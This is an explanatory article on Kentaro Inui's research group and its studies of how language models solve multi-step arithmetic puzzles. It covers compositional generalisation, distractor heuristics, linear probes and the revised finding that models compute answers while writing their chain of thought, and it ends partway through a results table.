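# Kentaro Inui's group on how language models do arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

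## The group, its equation puzzles and its methods

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Given an arithmetic problem, it usually writes some intermediate steps before its final answer. Everything it writes before that answer is called its chain of thought. Models tend to get more problems right when they write these steps than when they answer at once. It is less clear why, and even less clear whether the steps are the calculation itself or an account of a result the model had already computed. Since 2023, a group of researchers around the computer scientist Kentaro Inui has studied these questions using small equation puzzles that a person can solve in a few seconds.

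### The people and the papers

Inui is now a professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. According to MBZUAI's profile *Kentaro Inui*, he joined Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, in 2010 and led its Natural Language Processing Lab for over a decade. He also directs a team at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. The team's address is at Tohoku University, and RIKEN's page *Natural Language Understanding Team* lists both of the group's first authors, Keito Kudo and Yoichi Aoki, as part-time research workers.

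Kudo is a doctoral student at Tohoku. The publication list on Kudo's page, *Keito Kudo*, goes back to an August 2021 talk, with Aoki and Inui among the co-authors, about using artificial data to test numerical reasoning without distortion from surface cues. The idea behind the puzzles therefore predates the papers that used it.

Tatsuki Kuribayashi and Keisuke Sakaguchi co-wrote all four main papers with Kudo, Aoki and Inui. Kuribayashi wrote his doctoral thesis at Tohoku on how human language processing differs from that of language models, and is now an assistant professor in Abu Dhabi, according to MBZUAI's profile *Tatsuki Kuribayashi*. Sakaguchi came to Tohoku from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2022 and has been a full professor since April 2026, according to Tohoku University's entry on *Keisuke Sakaguchi*. Ana Brassard, a postdoctoral researcher at RIKEN, co-wrote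 three of the four papers.

Inui's team at RIKEN AIP says in its March 2026 poster, *Natural Language Understanding Team*, that it looks inside models because it thinks nobody can ensure generative AI is safe, fair and trustworthy without a mechanistic understanding of it. The poster divides the work into studying what single neurons do, what information a model's internal numbers encode, and which algorithms a model uses to reach an answer.

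The four main papers are these:

- **2023.** Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?*, tested whether models can combine arithmetic skills that they learned separately.
- **2023.** Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies*, compared different ways of writing out the steps.
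- **2024.** Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, examined how models choose the next step.
- **2024 to 2026.** Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, set out to find when a model arrives at its answer. They posted the paper in December 2024 and reversed a main finding in its third version. Kudo, Aoki, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) then published it in March 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, where CoT stands for chain of thought.

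Any result from the last of these needs its version attached, because the early abstract no longer states what the authors conclude.

### One puzzle, solved by hand

A typical puzzle from the timing study looks like this:

A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?

Someone reading from left to right can't solve the first equation immediately, because it depends on B, which has no value yet. The second equation gives B=5, and substituting that into the first gives A=1+5=6. The 5 is a sub-answer, which is the value of an intermediate variable used to reach the final answer.

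Small changes make the puzzle harder or easier in known ways. Swapping the equations and adjusting the letters to match, as in "A=2+3, B=1+A; B=?", keeps the arithmetic the same, but no variable depends on a later equation. Adding a third equation, C=4+5, after the second introduces a distractor, an equation that the answer does not need. In the second version of the timing study (April 2025), Kudo and colleagues defined five difficulty levels by the number of operations, the number of variables that depend on a later equation, and the number of distractors. The running example is their Level 3, with two operations, one such variable and no distractor. A program draws the letters, digits and plus or minus signs at random and keeps every value to a single digit, so puzzles at the same level differ in content but require the same procedure.

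The earlier papers use similar formats. In their 2023 paper on combining skills, Kudo and colleagues allowed numbers up to 99 and added operations that pick the larger or smaller of two numbers. The 2024 paper puts the equations into words. In one example, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy has 2 more than Walter, and the question is how many Judy has. A further sentence about Judy's mother is a distractor that shares a name with the question.

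### Why artificial puzzles, and what they cost

One advantage of equation puzzles over ordinary word problems is that a program can generate them at any length, whereas writing a varied set of word problems that take exactly ten steps is laborious. For their 2023 comparison of strategies, Aoki and colleagues trained models on problems that need one to five equations and tested them on problems that need up to twelve.

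Natural text also contains accidental regularities that a model can exploit to guess an answer without doing the reasoning. In 2023, Kudo and colleagues cited reports of such cues in DROP, a widely used reading test that involves arithmetic. The cues made it unclear how much arithmetic the successful models did. Bare equations give a model far less to exploit. When the group wants a misleading cue, as with Judy's mother, it can put one exactly where the experiment needs it. In 2024, Aoki and colleagues wanted a tailored distractor for each reasoning step but could not build this into GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, so they used GSM8K for a preliminary check and ran the main experiment on artificial data.

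Aoki and colleagues also argued in 2023 that a model that cannot solve puzzles such as "A=1, B=2+A; B=?" can hardly solve richer problems. This is plausible, but they present it as an assumption, and a model trained mostly on prose might conceivably do better on word problems than on equations. Even if the assumption holds, it supports only inferences from failure, and success on the puzzles implies little about word problems. The argument also doesn't help with questions about mechanism, such as when a value appears inside the model, because a model might process equations and sentences differently.

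The group concedes much of this. Both 2023 papers leave open whether the findings carry over to natural language. Kudo and colleagues added that they had chosen which kinds of difficulty to test from a rather human point of view, so models may struggle with factors the researchers did not think to vary.

### What happens inside the model

Before a model processes the puzzle, software splits the text into tokens, which here are mostly single letters, digits and signs. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models of the timing study. Each layer updates the list using the lists at other positions in the text. The list at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state and contains a few thousand numbers. The hidden states can be pictured as a grid, with the tokens along the bottom and the layers up the side.

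In the models of the timing study, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. No cell above "A=1+B" can hold the value of B, because "2+3" comes later in the puzzle. From the token "3" onwards, all the information needed to compute B=5 and A=6 is available, so a sufficiently capable model could solve the whole puzzle before writing anything.

The model then writes its output token by token, and each token becomes part of the text it reads next. For the running example, the expected output is "A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6". The last 6 is the final answer, and everything before it is the chain of thought. Once the model has written "B=5", it can look up that value in the text, so the chain can serve as a notepad, though the model may not rely on it.

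Researchers commonly get a model to do such a task in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on many solved problems, which changes its weights, the internal settings that determine how it computes. In prompting with examples, they leave the weights unchanged and place a few solved problems before the new one. The 2023 papers rely on fine-tuning, mostly of Google's T5 model, so they show what a model can learn from a training set the experimenters control. For the 2024 paper, Aoki and colleagues prompted four large models, including GPT-4, with four examples. In the timing study, Kudo and colleagues used three examples and checked that the models then solved nearly all the puzzles. Prompting shows how a finished model already behaves, but the experimenters don't know everything that went into its training.

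The 2024 paper also differs from the timing study in the evidence it used. Aoki and colleagues judged the models only by their written output and left the internal mechanism to future work. Studying that mechanism requires models whose hidden states can be inspected, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which Kudo and colleagues used as their main case.

### Reading a value with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one chosen value from the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, which people can't interpret by looking at them. The probe can help check whether the model has worked out B by the time it has read "B=2+3".

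Kudo and colleagues fix one cell of the grid, say the token "3" at some middle layer, and one variable, say B. They run the model on 10,000 puzzles of the same form and save the hidden state in that cell each time, together with the correct value of B. From these pairs the probe learns a set of weights w and a constant b for each digit d from 0 to 9. Given a hidden state h, it computes

score(d) = w_d · h + b_d

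which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus the constant, and it names the digit with the highest score. The researchers then test it on 2,000 new puzzles. If it names the right B nearly every time, the value is readable in that cell. They train a separate probe for every position, layer and variable, and the results together form a map of where each value can be read.

The probe is deliberately weak, because a more powerful classifier could extract the 2 and the 3 from the hidden state and add them itself, and the experimenters would wrongly credit the model with the sum. Even a linear probe can add two numbers, since addition is a weighted sum, but the random mixture of plus and minus signs makes it much harder for the probe to compute the answer itself. For example, 6−1 and 2+3 both equal 5, and 2+1 and 6−3 both equal 3, yet the two pairs contain the same digits and signs in the same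 places. If the hidden state only stored digits and signs separately, the probe's scores for each answer would add up to the same total over both pairs, so no choice of weights could get all four right. A probe that is almost always right is therefore good evidence that the model has done at least part of the work of combining the digits and signs.

### From reading to use

A probe can sometimes read a value from a hidden state even if the model does not use the value there. For the puzzle's distractor C=4+5, a probe might well read C=9, although the answer does not depend on C. The group later found a related gap in models that process images as well as text. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) could read the direction of arrows in diagrams from hidden states, even though such models struggle with questions about that direction.

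Testing whether a model uses the information in its hidden states requires changing them. Activation patching does this by replacing hidden states with those from a run on another problem. The running example has B=5 and A=6, while a sister puzzle, "A=1+B, B=2+4; A=?", has B=6 and A=7. The experimenter first runs the model on the running example and saves the hidden states in certain cells, such as those at the end of the second equation. The experimenter then runs the model on the sister puzzle and overwrites the hidden states in the same cells with the saved ones, leaving "2+4" unchanged in the input text.

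If the final answer changes from 7 to 6, it depends on the replaced cells. If it stays at 7, the model can reach its answer without what those cells contained. A change to 6 is more informative than a change to an arbitrary digit, which could simply mean that the intervention broke something. However, the saved states may carry the digit 3 along with the sum 5, so a successful patch shows that the answer depends on something in those cells, but not which part of their contents it depends on.

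### Answer first, or answer while writing

Kudo and colleagues used these tools to investigate whether a model reaches its answer before it writes an explanation, which they call think-to-talk, or while writing it, which they call talk-to-think. Under talk-to-think, someone who checks the written steps for mistakes is checking the calculation itself. Under think-to-talk, the steps are written after the calculation, so they can be flawless even if the model reached its answer another way.

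In the running example, think-to-talk predicts that a probe can read A=6 once the model has read the question, before the first token of the chain, whereas talk-to-think predicts that A=6 becomes readable only during the written steps. A model could also mix the two, with B=5 ready early and A=6 late. Timing alone can't show how the model reaches its final answer, because it might compute A=6 in advance and still recompute it from the "A=1+5" it has just written. Finding out which of these computations the answer depends on requires an intervention.

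## Combining arithmetic skills and choosing the next step

A person who can add two numbers and find a letter's value in a list can normally also solve "A=1+2, B=2+3; B=?" without having practised that kind of puzzle. In 2023, Kudo and colleagues tested whether language models can combine skills in this way and found that they mostly could not. The models they tested are now outdated, and the largest was a version of T5 with 3 billion weights. Models from 2024 solve similar puzzles almost perfectly when they write out their steps, but later experiments have found part of the same weakness in newer models.

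### The skill tree

Kudo and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can go beyond its training. Systematicity means solving new combinations of operations learned separately, such as the puzzle above after practice on "A=1+2; A=?" and "A=1, B=2; B=?". Productivity means solving longer puzzles of a familiar kind, such as one with three sums after practice with two. Substitutivity means staying as accurate when an unseen part replaces a familiar one, such as a variable named α instead of A.

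Their "skill tree" arranges ten types of puzzle by which types build on others. The researchers trained models on some types and tested them on a type that builds on those, to see which combinations fail. A program generated 100,000 training puzzles and 3,200 test puzzles for each type. They trained T5 models of three sizes, from 250 million to 3 billion weights, until the models solved at least 99.5% of puzzles of the types they were trained on, so failures on the later type can't come from not having learned the earlier ones. The test answers also stayed within the range of the training answers, so unfamiliar large numbers can't explain the failures either.

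The table gives the largest model's results for all nine pairings. The "first test" column shows its zero-shot accuracy, before any training on the combined or longer type. The last column shows an average over a period of further training on that type.

| Practised | Tested on | First test | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New combinations** | | | |
| A=1, B=2; B=? and A=1+2; A=? | A=1+2, B=2+3; B=? | 51.7% | 96.7% |
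| A=1+2; A=? and A=1, B=2, C=3; C=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4; C=? | 35.9% | 94.7% |
| The same two types and A=1, B=A; B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=B; C=? | 40.5% | 94.6% |
| The same three types | A=1, B=2, C=B+3; C=? | 58.1% | 94.2% |
| A=1, B=2; B=? and A=1+2; A=? and A=1, B=A; B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3; B=? | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| A=1, B=2, C=B+3; C=? and A=1+2, B=2+3, C=B; C=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4; C=? | 22.3% | 28.2% |
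| **Greater length** | | | |
| A=1, B=2; B=? | A=1, B=2, C=3; C=? | 100% | 100% |
| A=1+2, B=2+3; B=? | A=1+2, B=2+3, C=3+4; C=? | 100% | 100% |
| A=1+2, B=A+3; B=? | A=1+2, B=A+3, C=B+4; C=? | 60.6% | 62.7% |

New variable names changed the largest model's accuracy on the first test by at most 1.4 percentage points in any pairing. Increasing model size helped little on that test. BART, a different pre-trained model, showed the same overall pattern.

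The model solved every puzzle with three separate sums after practice with two sums, but only 35.9% after practice with single sums and with lists of plain numbers. The second kind of training never required the model to add and choose between equations in the same puzzle. Only the last equation matters for the answer, so a solver that added correctly but picked an equation at random would get about a third of these puzzles right. With two equations it would get about half, and the model scored 51.7% on those. These results are consistent with a model that can add but can't find the right sum, although the paper does not break down the wrong answers.

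### What made the combinations hard

To find the source of the difficulty, Kudo and colleagues replaced the number operations with operations on strings of digits, such as joining 12 and 34 to make 1234. A model can build such an answer by copying characters from the puzzle, whereas for 1+2 it needs arithmetic knowledge stored in its weights. The largest model scored 86.9% on the string version of the three-sum puzzle, compared with 35.9% on the arithmetic version. They concluded that the main difficulty was drawing on stored arithmetic knowledge.

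The appendix results for the other pairings make this conclusion doubtful. The largest model scored 32.0% on the string version of "A=1, B=2, C=B+3; C=?" and 58.1% on the arithmetic version. Where one computed value feeds into another, it scored 12.3% with strings and 27.5% with arithmetic. A model is less likely to guess a long string correctly than a small number, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, an operation that needs only copying did not reliably make combination easier.

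Writing out steps did not solve the problem either. After training that included the necessary calculations, the largest model scored 33.7% on the three-sum puzzle, compared with 35.9% without steps. The two scores are not quite comparable, because an answer with steps counted only if the steps also matched the expected ones. In five of the nine pairings, every model size scored 0.0%, even on the length test, where the largest model had scored 60.6% without steps. These uniform zeros suggest steps in the wrong form more than bad arithmetic.

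The researchers also compared the nine pairings to see which kind of added complexity went with low accuracy. The clearest link was with the number of references, meaning how often the right-hand side of an equation uses a variable. The rank correlation between added references and accuracy was −0.61, averaged over the three model sizes and both accuracy measures. They took this to mean that the models have difficulty keeping a computed result and using it in another calculation. The low scores on "A=1+2, B=A+3; B=?" fit that interpretation, but nine pairings are very few. With nine points, a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the six averaged correlations reached that.

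Kudo and colleagues then trained the models on the test type itself, which showed whether a model had only failed to transfer its skills or was also slow to learn the combination. They averaged accuracy over the first 100 checks, giving the first check 1,000 times the weight of the last, so only a model that learned quickly could score well. The largest model averaged 94.7% on the three-sum puzzle, which shows that it could easily learn the combination but had failed to transfer its separate skills to it. When one computed value fed into another, the average stayed close to the first-test score, so the model was also slow to learn from direct practice.

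### Writing out the search

A companion paper from the same year reports near-perfect scores on puzzles full of references. In it, Aoki and colleagues took T5-base, the smallest of the three T5 sizes, and varied the steps that it learned to write. In the puzzle "D=A+2, A=1, B=A+1, C=3+B; C=?", the first equation is a distractor, and the three strategies proceed as follows:

- **Shortest path.** The model writes A=1, works out B=2 and then C=5, and never mentions D.
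- **Exhaustive.** The model solves whichever equation it can, starting from the left, so it also works out D=3.
- **Backward.** The model starts from C=3+B, traces this back to B=A+1 and A=1, and then works out B=2 and C=5.

The model was trained on puzzles that need at most five equations. On puzzles that need twelve, it answered 77.7% correctly with shortest-path steps, 98.3% with exhaustive steps and 99.5% with backward steps. The shortest chain is harder to produce because the model must work out which equations lead to C before it writes anything. A backward chain writes out this search step by step, and an exhaustive chain makes most of it unnecessary.

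The actual mistakes were simpler than this explanation suggests. Among the 32 wrong shortest-path answers from one training run, the most common error was miscopying an equation (53%), for example writing B=6+A instead of B=2+A. Such errors almost disappeared with the other two strategies. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the hidden search causes these errors, but they did not test this.

The high scores also depended on having the model write one step at a time, with a program adding each step to the input before calling the model again. When the model had to write the whole chain at once, the backward and exhaustive strategies did not help. With shortest-path steps, the chains it wrote at once for the deepest puzzles were too short, probably because it had learned the typical length of a training chain.

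These results are consistent with the failures on the skill tree. The puzzles in the companion paper mix assignment, addition and reference at every depth from two upwards, so the model was trained on the combination and then had to repeat it more often, which is a matter of productivity. The worst results of Kudo and colleagues concern combinations that the model had never been trained on. Their study also used shortest-path written steps, the kind that held up worst in the companion paper.

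### Rules of thumb far from the goal

The 2024 study examined the search itself, this time in large prompted models. In the puzzle about Peggy, Walter and Judy, suppose a model has just written that Peggy has 5 apples. It could next use the sentence about Walter or the one about Judy's mother, who has 3 fewer apples than Peggy. Only Walter's number leads to Judy's, but a model that uses a heuristic (a rule of thumb) of choosing sentences that share words with the question will pick the one about Judy's mother.

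Aoki and colleagues first checked that models respond to such cues. They added one irrelevant sentence to each of 76 GSM8K problems and counted how often the models used it. When the sentence was about an unrelated person, PaLM 2 used it in 18.4% of problems and GPT-4 in 21.1%. When it was about a relative or neighbour of the person in the question, the figures rose to 57.9% for PaLM 2 and 35.5% for GPT-4. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also showed large increases.

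Other results were weaker or the opposite of what was expected. Moving the distractor nearer the beginning raised the rate at which three of the four models used it by 1.3 percentage points, or one problem out of 76. On artificial puzzles, shared words lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 21.0% to 15.0%, and GPT-4 almost never used a distractor of any kind. The researchers expected models to avoid sentences containing "not", but Llama 2 used these more often than the baseline sentences. Using a distractor also did not always lead to a wrong answer. When the distractor shared a name with the question, GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell only from 85.5% to 84.2%, though GPT-3.5's fell from 81.6% to 64.5%.

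For the main experiment, the researchers built artificial puzzles with five steps and a tailored distractor for each step they examined. They supplied the correct steps up to some point and recorded what the model chose next. The measure was

r = (distractor choices) / (distractor choices + correct choices)

so r = 0.5 is what a coin toss between the two would give. Models took the distractor more often when more steps remained, and r was typically above 0.5. The trend was clearest for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues infer that a model can look only a few steps ahead, and that it falls back on surface cues while the answer is out of range.

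The design leaves open an explanation other than limited foresight. Every puzzle had five steps, so a model closer to the answer had already seen more correct steps, and it may simply have continued the pattern. Puzzles of different lengths would separate the two explanations. Each curve also rests on only three steps, because the researchers left out the first and last as special cases. The study looked only at outputs, so limited foresight remains an interpretation.

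### Combining skills in newer models

T5's worst results came when it had to reuse a computed value. Newer models can do this within a single expression without writing out intermediate steps. *Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how Qwen2.5-14B computes expressions with two operations. For some expressions, the model formed the intermediate result in one set of layers and turned it into the final result in later ones.

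Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) applied it to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They removed the pattern A/B+C and everything built on it from the training puzzles. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use the missing patterns correctly. The model could already produce them before this training, but rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. It also kept practising division and addition in other combinations, which makes this an easier test than the one T5 failed.

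*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) comes closer to the original experiment, though it concerns lists and other data structures instead of arithmetic. He, Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another copy on sequences of operations. Training on single operations improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. This held for Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gap may come from accumulated errors, since a model that is right 99% of the time on each operation completes thirty in a row only 74% of the time. But the models trained on single operations did worst on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. Their accuracy on these tasks soon fell to almost zero, even though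 they handled the single operations nearly perfectly.

A very small network makes it easier to measure how much combined practice a model needs. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer model on puzzles such as "c=1, b=17, a=42; b+19=?", with sums that wrap around at 59. The model reached 99.4% on pairs of numbers that it had never added in any form. But it reliably added two variables only if the training data contained at least one such puzzle for every five with plain numbers. With enough of these puzzles, it used the same internal component to add plain numbers and variables. The T5 results fit this well, since practice with two sums was enough for a perfect score with three.

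Difficulty looking ahead also appeared in Countdown, where Park and colleagues found that expressions such as A/(B−C/D) were especially hard because the model must commit to the first division before writing the complicated part. Qwen2.5-1.5B was correct 61% of the time when it produced a division with one number on the left and three on the right, against 77% when the three numbers were on the left. The gap was smaller for the 7-billion-weight version, at 80% against 83%. A model trained on worked solutions instead of rewards showed no gap, so limited foresight may depend partly on how a model learned the task.

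### Distractors since 2024

Models still make more errors when a problem contains more irrelevant sentences. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated word problems with up to fifteen distractors. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy fell more steeply on problems with more steps. The accuracy of final answers fell less than that of the steps, much as GPT-4 in 2024 often reached the right answer after a detour.

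Training helps here too. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on problems with many distractors, and it got every step right in 78% of distractor problems no deeper than its training problems. The same model trained without distractors did so in 36%. The two models did equally well on problems of the same depth without distractors.

Distractors affect models trained to reason at length before answering less than standard models, but still reduce their accuracy. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that these reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points of accuracy when problems contained distractors, while using about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful distractors concerned people or things related to the one in the question, such as Judy's mother in a question about Judy. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended far more to the distracting text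 when it answered simple arithmetic problems wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model may also attend to a sentence in order to dismiss it.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced such errors inside Llama-3.3-70B. They took problems that the model got wrong because of a distracting clause and paired each with a version in which a harmless clause contained the same number. They used activation patching to copy hidden states from the run on the harmless version into the run on the distracting one. Patching before layer 22 of 80 fully restored the model's confidence in the right answer, but by layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicate that the model determines which operations to perform in these layers, before it fills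 in the numbers, so the distractor seems to corrupt the plan rather than the arithmetic.

Qu and Gomes also identified 134 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that pushed the model away from the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere. But doubling the output of the heads that pushed towards the distractor also corrected 33%, so the experiment is better evidence of where the failure occurs than of what each head does. Qu and Gomes did not test Aoki and colleagues' proposal that the failure becomes more likely further from the answer.

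## When the answer becomes readable inside the model

A model's written output shows which step it takes next, but not how much of the puzzle it has already solved. To find that out, the group had to look at hidden states, and its conclusion changed twice in two years. In March 2024, the group reported that a pre-trained model calculates while it writes. The first two versions of the timing study, from December 2024 and April 2025, reported instead that models work out simple sub-answers before they write anything. The third version, from September 2025, again reported that models calculate while they write, and the paper published in March 2026 keeps that conclusion.

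### A first attempt with Mistral

The earliest of these results comes from a short conference paper in Japanese, *算術推論問題における自己回帰型言語モデルの内部機序* ("Internal mechanisms of autoregressive language models in arithmetic reasoning problems"). Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) first trained two small models from scratch to answer without written steps. The test puzzles had the form "A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=?", where C is a distractor. They trained one model only on puzzles of this form, so it never needed the third equation, and the other on random combinations of up to three equations. Both solved more than 98% of the test puzzles.

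The probe in this paper was a two-layer network that estimated a variable's value. The researchers scored it by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. In both models, B became readable right after "B=2+3", and A immediately after that, so the models seemed to calculate each value as soon as they had the information. The correlation for the distractor C reached about 0.9 in the model with varied training, but at most about 0.7 in the model that never needed C.

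After checking the method on models whose behaviour they could roughly predict, Kudo and colleagues applied it to Mistral 7B, a pre-trained model. They prompted it with three puzzles and their worked solutions, and it solved 98.3% of the new ones. The correlations for A and B stayed low while Mistral read the puzzle and rose only while it wrote the chain of thought. The correlation for C never exceeded about 0.6. They concluded that Mistral calculates as it writes and skips equations it does not need, though they tested only one pre-trained model with one prompt.

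### Putting a date on each value

The timing study extended this to nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights, all released in 2024: four Qwen2.5 models, two Yi-1.5 models, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral-Nemo. On Level 3 puzzles, such as the running example "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", seven models produced exactly the expected chain and answer every time. Mistral-Nemo did so in 99.6% of puzzles and Llama 3.2 in 97.6%.

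Kudo and colleagues replaced the two-layer network with linear probes. These gave them hundreds of accuracy figures per variable, which they reduced to a single position:

t*(v) = min { t : max over l of acc(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

Here acc(t, l, v) is the accuracy, on the 2,000 test puzzles, of the probe that reads variable v at token position t and layer l. t* is the first position where the probe at the best layer exceeds 90% accuracy. Positions count from the start of the chain, so t is negative in the puzzle and zero or more in the model's output. A negative t* means the value was readable before the model began to write.

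In the published results for the running example, the best probe for B in Qwen2.5-7B first exceeds 90% accuracy at position 16, inside the written equation "B=5" and one token before the 5, so t*(B) = 16. The best probe for A first exceeds 90% at position 36, in the last equation, "A=6", so t*(A) = 36. Both values would be negative if the model computed B=5 and A=6 before writing anything, which it could do in principle.

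t* does not distinguish an accuracy of 89% from one of 10%, so the researchers also report the highest accuracy anywhere in the puzzle and the highest anywhere in the output. Of these two figures, the one for the puzzle changed between versions.

### How the finding reversed

In the first two versions, a probe could read B from Qwen2.5-7B with 99.7% accuracy before the chain began. For A, which needs two operations, the best accuracy at that stage was 54.7%. Kudo and colleagues therefore described models as mixing the two modes, solving one-step problems while reading and leaving longer calculations for the chain. The distractor C was readable with 99.1% accuracy. They took this as a sign of brute force, in which the model calculated whatever it could, including values the answer didn't depend on. Both findings differed from the group's results for Mistral a few months earlier.

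The third version added a rule that no arithmetic expression could appear in both the probe's training puzzles and its test puzzles. If "2+3" occurred in training, no test puzzle contained it. The stated purpose was "to prevent the probe itself from performing arithmetic". The fourth version, posted on 19 March 2026 with the published text, describes the danger as the probe "simply memorizing (sub-)answers".

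Memorising is easy here because there are so few expressions. With single digits and a single-digit result, there are 55 possible sums and 55 possible differences. Without the rule, each of these 110 expressions appears on average about 90 times in 10,000 training puzzles, so the probe's training data will include nearly every expression in the test.

Suppose that the model has read "2+3" and combined the three tokens into a pattern of numbers, u(2+3), that identifies this expression but does not contain its sum. A hidden state with a few thousand numbers has room for 110 such patterns that barely overlap. The probe can then learn the weights

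w_5 = u(2+3) + u(1+4) + u(6−1) + …

with one term for every expression that equals 5. Any hidden state containing one of these patterns gets a high score for 5, and the probe names the right digit. The addition table is then in the probe's weights, and the model need not have added anything. The random mixture of plus and minus signs does not stop a probe from looking up whole expressions in this way.

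If "2+3" is missing from the training puzzles, w_5 has no term for it and the lookup fails. A model that has calculated the sum should produce a pattern for 5 that "2+3" and "6−1" share. The probe can learn that pattern from "6−1" and detect it in "2+3".

Under the new rule, accuracy before the chain fell from 99.7% to 50.5% for B and from 54.7% to 17.9% for A. During the chain, accuracy reached 100% for B, while for A it reached 97.4% in one of the paper's tables and 100% in another. Accuracy for the distractor fell from 99.1% to 43.7%, and Kudo and colleagues now concluded that the model skips calculations it does not need.

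The pattern of results suggests that the new rule caused this reversal, though this is an inference. In Level 1, where the second equation states B=2, probes still read B with 100% accuracy before the chain. Scores are low only for values that need a calculation, which a probe could previously have looked up.

The new conclusion also agrees with the 2024 Japanese paper, which had no such rule. That paper used a two-layer probe, which is in principle better at memorising than a linear one. But Kudo and colleagues updated its weights only 30 times, once per training round, using all 10,000 examples each time. That may have been too little training for the probe to memorise individual expressions.

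The finding changed, and the title changed with it from a question to an assertion. In the published abstract, Kudo and colleagues write that models have not derived an answer when they receive the input and instead compute answers and sub-answers "on the fly".

### Results across the five levels

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues report the revised results in a second Japanese paper, *多段算術推論タスクにおける思考の連鎖の忠実性* ("Faithfulness of chain of thought in multi-step arithmetic reasoning tasks", March 2026), which gives these figures for Qwen2.5-7B. "Operations" is the number of additions or subtractions needed to find the value, and the last column gives the equation in which a probe first exceeds 90%.

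| Level and puzzle | Value | Operations | Best before chain | Best during chain | First above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A=1+B, B=2; A=? | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% | "A=3" in the chain |
| | B | 0 | 100% | 100% | "B=2" in the puzzle |
| 2: A=2+3, B=1+A; B=? | A | 1 | 49.2% | 100% | "A=5" in the chain |
| | B | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% | "B=6" in the chain |
| 3: A=1+B, B=2+3; A=? | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% | "A=6" in the chain |
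| | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% | "B=5" in the chain |
| 4: A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5; A=? | A | 2 | 17.2% | 100% | "A=6" in the chain |
| | B | 1 | 47.7% | 100% | "B=5" in the chain |
| | C | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% | never |
| 5: A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2; A=? | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% | "A=6" in the chain |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% | "B=5" in the chain |
| | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% | "C=3" in the chain |

For every value that needs a calculation and appears in the chain, accuracy first exceeds 90% in the equation that states its result. Before the chain, accuracy depends mostly on how much work the value takes. It is 44% to 51% for one operation on two given digits, 35.8% when the model must also look up a variable, and 17% to 23% for two or more operations. Extra time to calculate does not seem to help. In Level 2, the model reads "A=2+3" first, then another equation and the question, yet accuracy for A reaches only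 49.2% before the chain.

The high accuracy during the chain is less informative than it looks. A model chooses its next token by rescaling its last hidden state and scoring every candidate with a weighted sum of the numbers in it, which is almost exactly what a linear probe does. A model that reliably writes "B=5" must therefore hold the 5 in readable form one token earlier, however it arrived at the value. Two of the Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter one and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass 90% for B only one token before that point. So the case for calculation during the chain depends on the low accuracy before the chain starts.

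The figures for Level 4 also complicate the claim about distractors. Before the chain, the distractor C is readable with 43.7% accuracy and the necessary B with 47.7%, so the model fully calculates neither in advance. Qwen2.5-7B seems to treat the two equations much the same while reading, and in the earlier versions the probes could recover both values almost perfectly. Only later does the model treat them differently, when it writes out B's value and never returns to C. It had a chance to tell them apart earlier, because the three solved examples in its prompt have the same form as the test puzzle, with an irrelevant third equation.

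### Partial information before the chain

The next table gives the best accuracy before the chain for each of the nine models on the Level 3 puzzle, from Kudo and colleagues' 2026 Japanese paper.

| Model | A, the final answer | B, the sub-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.6% | 56.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 17.8% | 36.9% |
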